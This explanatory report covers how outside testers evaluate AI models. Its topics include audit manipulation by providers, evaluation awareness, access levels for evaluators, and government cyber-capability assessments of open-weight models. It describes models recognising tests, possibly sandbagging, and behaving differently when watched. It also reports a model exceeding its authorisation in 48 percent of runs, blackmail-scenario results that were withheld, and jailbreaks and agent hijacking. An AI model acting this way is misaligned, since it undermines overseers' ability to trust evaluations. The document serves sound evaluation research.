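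A similar argument had followed a test in January 2024, in which about 50 experts, including election officials, rated half of the answers from five models inaccurate. The organisers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that they had used developer interfaces (APIs), which don't always give the same answers as the chatbots. Meta objected that the test did not mirror what people experience with a chatbot. Its spokesman said that developers who build on its models should read its guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections, according to PBS. Results from an API therefore matter for the products that other companies build on it, even if they are weaker evidence about the developer's own app.

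The 2024 testers later switched to the free consumer versions, which answered the objection about the interface. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes asking four chatbots six questions each to see whether they sent voters to trustworthy websites, as the companies had promised. But the testers chose questions that models had already got wrong, so the results can't be used as a general error rate.

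The products in the 2026 test were also changing during the month the sample covered. On 14 October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) announced stronger election safeguards. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude would start giving state-specific answers about polling places and identification later that month. On 20 October, the last day covered by the data, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) said that ChatGPT now showed registration deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, the group behind TurboVote. When Gardner published the error rates on 26 October, they may have been accurate for the answers collected but already out of date for voters using ChatGPT that day.

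### What a report has to record

To repeat a test, someone else needs more than the model's name and the month it was tested. Euro NCAP publishes the software version of each car it rates, but a hosted AI product has no single version number that covers its weights, instructions, filters and search. Testers have to record each of these separately, as far as they can see them.

| What to record | What it helps others find out |
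|---|---|
| The exact model name requested, any version name returned, and the time of each request | Whether an update came before, during or after the test |
| The company that served the model, and any precision it states | Whether the tester may have had a compressed or substituted copy |
| App, website or API, with the account type, location and language | Which group of users the result describes |
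| The tester's system prompt, or a note that the provider's was hidden | Whether instructions could explain the answers |
| Temperature, reasoning setting, length limit and web search, including whether each answer used it | Whether another tester asked for the same kind of answer |
| Full answers, with refusals, errors, links and banners | Whether a different scoring rule would change the result |

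Someone who downloads the weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, can identify the exact file and let others run it. With a hosted model, testers can partly make up for not having the file by asking a small set of control questions several times on the first day and again on the last, then using Gao and colleagues' method to check whether the answers have shifted. They need to collect the first answers at the start, because they can't get them after the provider changes the model. If they use an API to study an app, they can also put some of the questions to both and publish both sets of answers side by side.

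Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions end. An ordinary customer can do much the same by writing, for example, that a result applies to the free version of a chatbot, with search on, between two dates. After the provider retires that version, others can still rescore the saved answers.

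## Whether the developer or the model can recognise a test

A tester who buys access anonymously gets the ordinary product only while they look like an ordinary customer. The provider might recognise the tester from the account, payment or pattern of requests, and could then give that account better answers. The model might also recognise the test from the wording of the prompts.

### How a provider could spot a tester

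The provider of a hosted model usually knows the email address and payment card behind an account, when its requests arrive and roughly where they come from. A university billing address is an obvious clue that the account is being used for testing. Unusual traffic is another, such as hundreds of questions about voting in ten states with no follow-ups, which few customers would send. The provider can also recognise questions from a published benchmark, whoever sends them. Using another company's service hides a tester's account from the developer but doesn't change the questions.

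If a provider did treat testers specially, the published result would mix two failure rates. Suppose a chatbot fails on 20 percent of ordinary users' questions but on only 1 percent of questions from accounts that the provider recognises as testers'. If the provider recognises half of the test accounts, and each account asks the same number of questions, the test reports:

(0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 10.5%

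That is about half the rate users experience. If the provider recognised nine in ten accounts, the measured rate would be 2.9 percent. Asking more questions would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

Testers can sometimes detect that a provider has recognised some of their accounts by comparing results between accounts. If, for example, the unrecognised accounts each had about 40 failures in 200 questions and the recognised ones had about two, the gap would be far too large to be chance. But if the provider recognised every account, they would all have about two failures, and testers would see no difference between them.

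### What theory says about a company that adapts

Researchers have worked out what an algorithm auditor can learn from a company that adapts its behaviour. They mostly study systems that answer yes or no, such as a model that approves loans, and measure the gap between two groups' approval rates. Their theorems don't apply directly to chatbots, but the reasoning is useful.

A company could lie about why it made a decision. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and gives another reason. A service can make a discriminatory decision, then build a second model that reaches the same decision about that person without using the forbidden information, and explain the second model instead. The explanation fits the person's case, so it can't expose the lie by itself. Explanations given to different people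 must conflict somewhere, but in practical settings a user who collects several is unlikely to find a conflict. Testers are safer ignoring the explanations and comparing decisions about people who differ in only one respect.

A company could also answer honestly during an audit and change its model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, assume that the company can later change any answer except those it gave the auditor, who could ask the same questions again. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would stay within a set margin of the truth whatever else the company changed. An audit based on a random sample can fail this standard. Suppose an auditor randomly checks 100 of a group's 200 loan applicants and finds that the company approved 50 of them. The estimate of 50 percent may be accurate at the time, but the company could later move the group's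 approval rate to anywhere between 25 and 75 percent by changing its decisions on the other 100.

Yan and Zhang's auditor can do better if they know what type of model the company uses. If the model follows a simple rule, a few well-chosen questions can reveal how it will answer many others. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that this advantage disappears if the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. One answer then reveals nothing about the next, so no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random. Large language models are very flexible, so testers who worry about later changes probably have to keep testing.

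Neither of these results covers a company that recognises the auditor and answers it differently from everyone else. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study the worst case, in which the company receives all the auditor's questions at once and knows they are a test. The company works out its real answers, then changes as few as it can to make them look fair. The auditor's only defence is prior knowledge, such as a set of examples with known correct answers. Making an unfair model look fair usually means giving some wrong answers, so too many errors on those examples suggest manipulation.

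The auditor has to keep these examples secret. If the company knows them, it can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Even with secret examples, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups in experiments with employment data and celebrity photographs. As the auditor used more examples, up to 5,000, the gap a company could hide shrank towards zero when the task was to tell whether someone was smiling. It didn't disappear on harder tasks, because honest models make more mistakes on those. The auditor therefore has to tolerate more errors, and a dishonest company can hide a gap among them.

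Prior knowledge would help testers even less with many chatbot tests. If a company recognised the testers and wanted to look good in a test of voting information, it would give them the right deadlines. A secret list of the right deadlines would only confirm that those answers were correct. The testers would need to see other people's answers to find out whether those were wrong.

### Comparing the test with what users see

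*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) shows that an auditor with only one source, such as an official interface for auditors, can't detect when a company makes its answers there look compliant. Comparing those answers with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see, can reveal the difference.

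The two sources may disagree even if the company is honest, so the auditor first estimates how often that would happen, then checks whether they disagree more often. The estimate can't come from the company, which could exaggerate the normal rate of disagreement to cover its manipulation. In a simulation with census data, the method detected manipulation 70 percent of the time using 127 cross-checks out of a budget of 750 queries. The auditor in that simulation had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2 percent of the time.

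People who test chatbots could have volunteers ask the same questions from their own accounts, then compare the two sets of answers using Gao and colleagues' statistical test for whether two models are the same. Both sets should come from the app or both from the API. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, found that apps and APIs differed in whether they showed sources and in which websites they cited. A difference between a tester's API results and a volunteer's app results is therefore not by itself a sign of manipulation.

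Another defence is to hide the test questions among many others. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) first shows how few answers a company may need to change if it knows the questions. If a test covers 400 people split equally between two groups, and the gap between the groups is one percentage point above the permitted limit, the company can pass by changing two answers.

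Under the paper's method, the company must instead answer a larger set of questions, say 2,000, and commit to its answers. The auditor then uses encryption to read 400 of them without revealing which ones. By the paper's formula, the company would have to change about 220 answers to have a 95 percent chance of passing. Changing that many answers makes the company easier to catch. If the auditor includes five questions for which it already knows the model's real answers, and the company has an 80 percent chance of missing each one, the chance of exposing the changes rises from about 2 percent to about 37 percent.

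An ordinary customer can't make a company commit to 2,000 answers, so the full method needs the company's cooperation or a legal power. But customers can supply the questions with known answers by asking them beforehand through an ordinary account. They can also mix test questions with everyday ones so that their traffic looks less unusual.

### Whether AI providers have done this

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has identified outside testers' accounts and given them better answers than other customers got. The nearest cases involve social media companies. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's searchable public library of advertisements, which regulators in Japan were checking for scams. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. This made Meta's advertising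 look cleaner to the regulators than it was.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues mention that researchers found significant differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections, though these could have had innocent causes. Meta itself supplied a special version of Llama 4 to a public leaderboard, so it didn't need to identify a tester.

AI providers change how they respond according to the subject of a request. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards would at first block some harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, received Opus 4.8's answers on roughly 8 percent of its tasks and included them in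 Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

These safeguards responded to the subject of a question, so a customer who asked the same question as a tester would presumably have got the same treatment. Anthropic had also planned to weaken some answers about developing advanced AI models without telling the user, but it gave up the secrecy within two days, after heavy criticism. The episode shows that a provider can alter its answers without users noticing, but not that any provider has done so to deceive testers.

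The lack of evidence of special treatment is only partly reassuring, because it would be hard to see from outside. But a company would need some of its staff to set up the deception and keep quiet about it, and exposure could badly damage its reputation. Even testers with inside access can't fully rule out special treatment. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. They say that only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception, and that it isn't feasible yet.

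### How well models recognise tests

There is much more evidence that models can recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure it systematically. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, then showed them to nine leading models and asked in several ways whether each came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises and updates their measurement.

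Each model's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with newer models and a new set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families.

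| Family | AUROC, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models from various developers | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The scores depend partly on the method. Needham and colleagues chose questions that worked well on GPT-4.1, then used them on every model. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model separately and found that a fixed set could understate a model's ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08. They also found that every model they asked judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like real use, so a poor mix of transcripts can make a model seem better or worse at recognising tests than it is.

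A more basic limit is that the researchers asked the models directly whether they were being tested. A model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question during an ordinary task, so Li and colleagues treat the models' scores as an upper limit on how often they recognise tests unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has yet checked.

### What models mention and what they represent internally

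Researchers can also look for unprompted comments from a model about being tested. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of scheming test runs. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during its training.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models, using 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two and used that difference to score new prompts.

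For all six models, the score at the best layer separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses showed no sign that it was aware of being tested. Models were also not reliably more likely to mention being tested on the prompts that scored as most test-like. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can repeat this kind of study, but customers of a closed model have to rely on its developer to do it.

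Developers now publish some of these measurements in their system cards. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's internal activity suggested it suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and says the model does not always mention this awareness. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

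### How recognition can distort a result

Evaluation awareness affects a measurement only if the model behaves differently because of it. A model might behave better because it expects someone to check its answers, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities. A model can also recognise a safety test but misunderstand its purpose. In an example from OpenAI, a model should refuse dangerous instructions but concludes that the testers want it to follow all instructions.

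Anthropic found that recognising a test had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour. In some other cases, testers have doubted or withheld their results because of such recognition. Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The company explained that the model had often said it was being tested and probably recognised the scenarios at other times too (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal assessment of a leading model for a similar reason.

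A good score is therefore harder to interpret than it used to be. OpenAI tested whether models facing a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test more often, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

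Anonymity can't prevent a model from recognising a test, because the clues are in the prompt or the test environment. An anonymous tester who sends a well-known benchmark question, or an elaborate story about a model that discovers a crime, sends the same words as everyone else who runs that test. The model usually receives no information about who is paying for the account.

### How far realistic tests help

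Testers can make their prompts look more like real use. To check whether a chatbot gives the right voter registration deadline, a tester can ask for it as a voter would. The provider may notice thousands of such questions, but the model normally processes only one conversation at a time, and that conversation contains little to indicate a test.

Disguising a test is harder when the model has to carry out a long task. Li and colleagues included transcripts from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, and from a set of software-engineering problems. When they asked GPT-5.4 what had motivated the exchanges, it almost always answered that someone had a practical task to complete. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it classed more than 89 percent as tests. The tasks seemed genuine, but the model recognised them as tests from something else, perhaps their format or its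 familiarity with public benchmarks.

The test environment can also contain clues. In April 2026 AISI, the UK institute, reported on an open-source agent running in a closed-off environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Testers need to check the environment's file names, account details and old records as carefully as the instructions they write.

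Real conversations provide more natural prompts. OpenAI researchers have proposed removing the last answer from one and asking a new model to write its own. Outsiders can do the same with public collections of conversations, though a model may have seen those in training. Replacing only the last answer also leaves the original model's earlier answers in place. Even when Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, how realistic it seemed still depended on which company's model had written the original.

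The most direct check for evaluation awareness is to compare a model's failure rates in tests and in real use. If a chatbot gets 20 percent of deadlines wrong in both, evaluation awareness probably isn't distorting that result much. Providers have the records for this comparison, but outsiders have to ask users to donate their conversations. Donors may not be typical users, and they may ask about different things from the testers, so a gap between the two rates isn't necessarily due to evaluation awareness.

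Donated conversations are also a poor way to study rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a collection of 10,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of containing no examples. Testers therefore have to create circumstances likely to produce the behaviour, and a model can more easily recognise an unusual scenario as a test.

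## What a public interface shows about capabilities and safeguards

Even when neither the developer nor the model detects a test, the result depends on how much access the tester has to the model. A public interface suits tests of safeguards, because the tester meets the same filters and refusals as customers and attackers. It is less useful for measuring capabilities. If a chatbot refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the tester learns that the safeguards stopped that request, but not whether the model could have written the code. A capability score from a public interface is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do.

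### Why a public test can understate ability

Suppose a tester gives a hosted model 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 40 and fails 35, and the provider's filters block the other 25. The product scores 40 percent. Without the filters, the model would have scored between 40 percent, if it had failed all the blocked tasks, and 65 percent, if it had solved them all. The tester can't narrow that range without a version that has no filters. The model might also be able to score above 65 percent, because it might have solved some of the 35 failed tasks with a better prompt or more attempts.

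Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send, may leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically significant result. A small budget can have the same effect. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs through a long simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens per run. At list prices, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A tester who could afford only a tenth of those tokens would probably see the models get less far. AISI still thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it hadn't looked for the best set-up for each one.

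Customers often can't see a model's full reasoning. A wrong answer may mean that the model lacked the ability or that it had it but held back, and the two can look identical from outside. Charnock and colleagues say raw reasoning traces can help testers tell them apart. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples the tester chooses, can also bring out abilities that no prompt has revealed. Some providers sell a form of fine-tuning, but Charnock and colleagues count unfiltered fine-tuning as special access.

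Test results can overstate a model's capabilities, so they are not always a lower bound. A benchmark score will be too high if the model saw the questions during training or found the answers through web search. A simulated target can also be easier to attack than a real one.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities. Each level covers model access, time and information about the model, and includes everything in the level before it.

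| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, raw reasoning, checkpoints, a version without safety training, filters that the tester can switch off | System prompt, broad outline of the training data, summary of the company's own test results, how well its filters perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, the probabilities of output tokens, the filters' responses | Tool and sampling settings, how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
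| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal activity, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct tests of the filters | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as when a release decision depends on the results. They read the EU's code of practice as making AL1 the minimum for outside evaluators, but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation.

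An ordinary customer of a closed model may have more time than AL1 requires, but gets less access and information. Charnock and colleagues expect that even evaluators with AL1 would probably find only obvious vulnerabilities.

Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't fit any one level. They can examine and retrain the model as freely as an AL3 evaluator, with no deadline. But they may know less about the training data and the company's own tests than an AL1 evaluator, and they can't inspect filters that run only on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access doesn't appear to make up for the lack of another.

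Developers have reasons to restrict the deeper levels of access. An evaluator could leak or misuse a version without safety training, and access to a model's internals could reveal valuable details of how the company built it. Charnock and colleagues think secure servers, confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire could probably keep these risks manageable. All these measures require an agreement with the developer.

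### Whether outputs are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It compares black-box testing to judging software without being able to read or change its code.

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss failures that ordinary test questions don't trigger, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it receives a particular input. With white-box access, testers can search for failures systematically by using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output. Black-box access allows only four of the ten testing techniques that Casper and colleagues list.

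Black-box testers can't study the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from a filter or the model itself. A model might also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knew the test could correct the answers it covered without fixing the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. Downloading the weights doesn't provide these, so testers would need to get them from the developer even for many open-weight models.

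The main reply is that many harms are visible in a model's outputs. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline does harm regardless of what happened inside the model. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for deeper access and compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, but they accept that outsiders' black-box tests have shown promising results in identifying risks.

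Government testers have found serious problems this way for years. In April 2024 the UK institute tested publicly available models and found their safeguards vulnerable to even basic jailbreaks (AISI, *Fourth progress report*, 2024). More recently the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

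Both sides have a point, because finding a harm takes much less access than ruling one out. One bad answer proves that the model can give it, but testers who find none may have asked the wrong questions. For example, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese but 7 percent in English. CAISI needed only the model's outputs to find this, but a tester who asked only in English would have missed most of the problem.

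Deeper access would make the search for failures more thorough, but it still wouldn't prove that a model is safe. It would help most with explaining a failure or judging whether a developer has really fixed one.

### GLM-5.2 and American models without filters

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much the version tested can matter. CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards off, so that filters wouldn't block tasks the models could do. It tested safeguards on the versions available to the public. GLM-5.2 had no system-level safeguards in either set of tests. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training.

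The table gives some of the capability scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
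| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

If CAISI had used ordinary accounts, filters would probably have blocked some of the hacking tasks and lowered the American models' scores. GLM-5.2 would then have looked closer to the leading models than it was.

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, but 36 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private one. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private result may be more trustworthy. But the benchmarks test different skills, so the larger gap doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 was trained on the public questions.

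CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK institute, AISI, used its own tasks and found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in long simulated attacks. The similar results from two institutes make the finding more credible than either test would alone.

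CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token budgets. A tester's set-up can therefore cause a score to understate a model's capabilities even after the filters are gone.

### What the safeguard scores mean

CAISI compared American products with their filters to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, without any. CAISI warned that results through Z.ai's own API might differ. If Z.ai filters that service, its customers will get more refusals than CAISI did, so the comparison may misrepresent the service. It is still a fair comparison of what each offers to someone who wants to misuse it, since that person could download GLM-5.2 and avoid Z.ai's filters.

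GLM-5.2 refused most of the plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a publicly available jailbreak. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI didn't score whether the answers were correct, so the biology result could overstate the practical danger.

Breaking through a safeguard shows that it is weak, but failing to break through may only mean that the attacks were weak. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks for hijacking a model while it works as an agent, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2's perfect score against the known attacks would have been misleading by itself, because it appeared to resist the new ones for less time than the American closed models did, though for longer than the other open-weight models in the test.

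Tests of its successor, GLM-5.3, were less favourable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its safeguards are better. But the weights are public, so people without that interest can check the result.

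CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues quote. According to AsiaOne, Irregular also found it the strongest open model it had tested. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once.

### Kimi K3 and a restricted set of tests

The British and American institutes had less access to Moonshot's next major model when they tested it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only some of their hacking tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe further.

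It's unclear whether Moonshot took part in the assessment. The institutes may have bought access like any other customer, or Moonshot may have arranged it for them. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were public, which suggests that it didn't yet have them. The assessment therefore can't safely be counted as either cooperative testing or testing without permission.

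| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | 28.5 steps |
| Full completions of that attack in 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the best two |

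The American models again ran without system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks.

The simulated attack, called The Last Ones, takes place in a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gives it access. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built a route through it. The model might do much worse against a well-defended company.

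One success in ten attempts is also a very rough measure of reliability. By a standard calculation, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average number of steps uses information from all ten attempts, so it is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind the American models.

The institutes also combined benchmark results into one overall hacking score, using a method based on item response theory. Psychologists developed this theory to work out students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

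chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. CAISI scales its charts so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. On the same task, a model 400 points stronger would have odds of ten to one, or a 91 percent chance.

The method lets testers compare models that took different sets of tasks, but they need enough tasks to estimate a model's ability well. Kimi K3's score was based on only the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the other models' scores were based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes therefore gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of uncertainty. Even that margin may not include all the uncertainty, because a model that is unusually good or bad at developing exploits could rank differently on other skills.

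Small changes in a test can matter too. The Kimi K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, while CAISI reported 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9, earlier the same month. The institutes don't explain the difference. It is too small to change the ranking, but it would slightly distort a comparison that took each model's score from a different publication.

### Objections to CAISI's targets and benchmarks

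CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek raised the question of whether a government can fairly test a rival country's products. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Using a common jailbreak, it found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

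One objection to CAISI's evaluations is that they focus on Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". NIST's list of CAISI's later work includes assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. These assessments include American models mainly for comparison. Readers therefore learn a lot about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but can't assume that CAISI would publish an American model's weaknesses as prominently.

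These models are still worth testing because they were among the strongest open-weight models when they came out, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous. CAISI can also test them without asking permission. The choice of models doesn't make any particular score wrong, and a gap of 94 percent to 8 percent is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone.

The choice of benchmarks and comparisons is harder to defend against, because it can change a conclusion even when every number is correct. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, citing an American model that matched the best DeepSeek model's performance for 35 percent less on average. In 2026 AISI compared a newer DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, with Opus 4.5 on tasks that both always solved, and found that Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro 28 cents.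 Both findings can be right, because the models and tasks were different, but a reader who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about what Chinese models cost in general.

Estimates of how far behind China is vary in the same way. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On short hacking tasks, AISI found it comparable to a model released five months earlier. In the long simulated attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model in hacking even at release.

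Some of these choices are hard to check because CAISI's private benchmarks don't let outsiders see whether the questions favour certain models. CAISI partly addresses this by also using public benchmarks and describing its settings in detail. AISI's separate tests are probably the best check, although the two institutes work together and their governments are close allies.

### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

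A test that finds no failures can still leave room for a great many of them in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model fails once in 1,000 conversations on average, a tester who runs 3,000 trials has about a 5 percent chance (0.999^3,000) of seeing no failures. So a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials still can't confidently rule out a failure rate just under 0.1 percent. At that rate, 10 million similar conversations would produce about 10,000 failures.

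Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. The costs below assume one cent per question and answer, as in the earlier example of $10 per million tokens.

| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10 million conversations at that rate | Cost of the trials |
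|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | $3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | $30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | $300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 | $30,000 |

A small group can afford to ask a model thousands of short questions, but not to run thousands of long agent tasks. At $85 per run, 3,000 runs of AISI's simulated attack would cost about $255,000.

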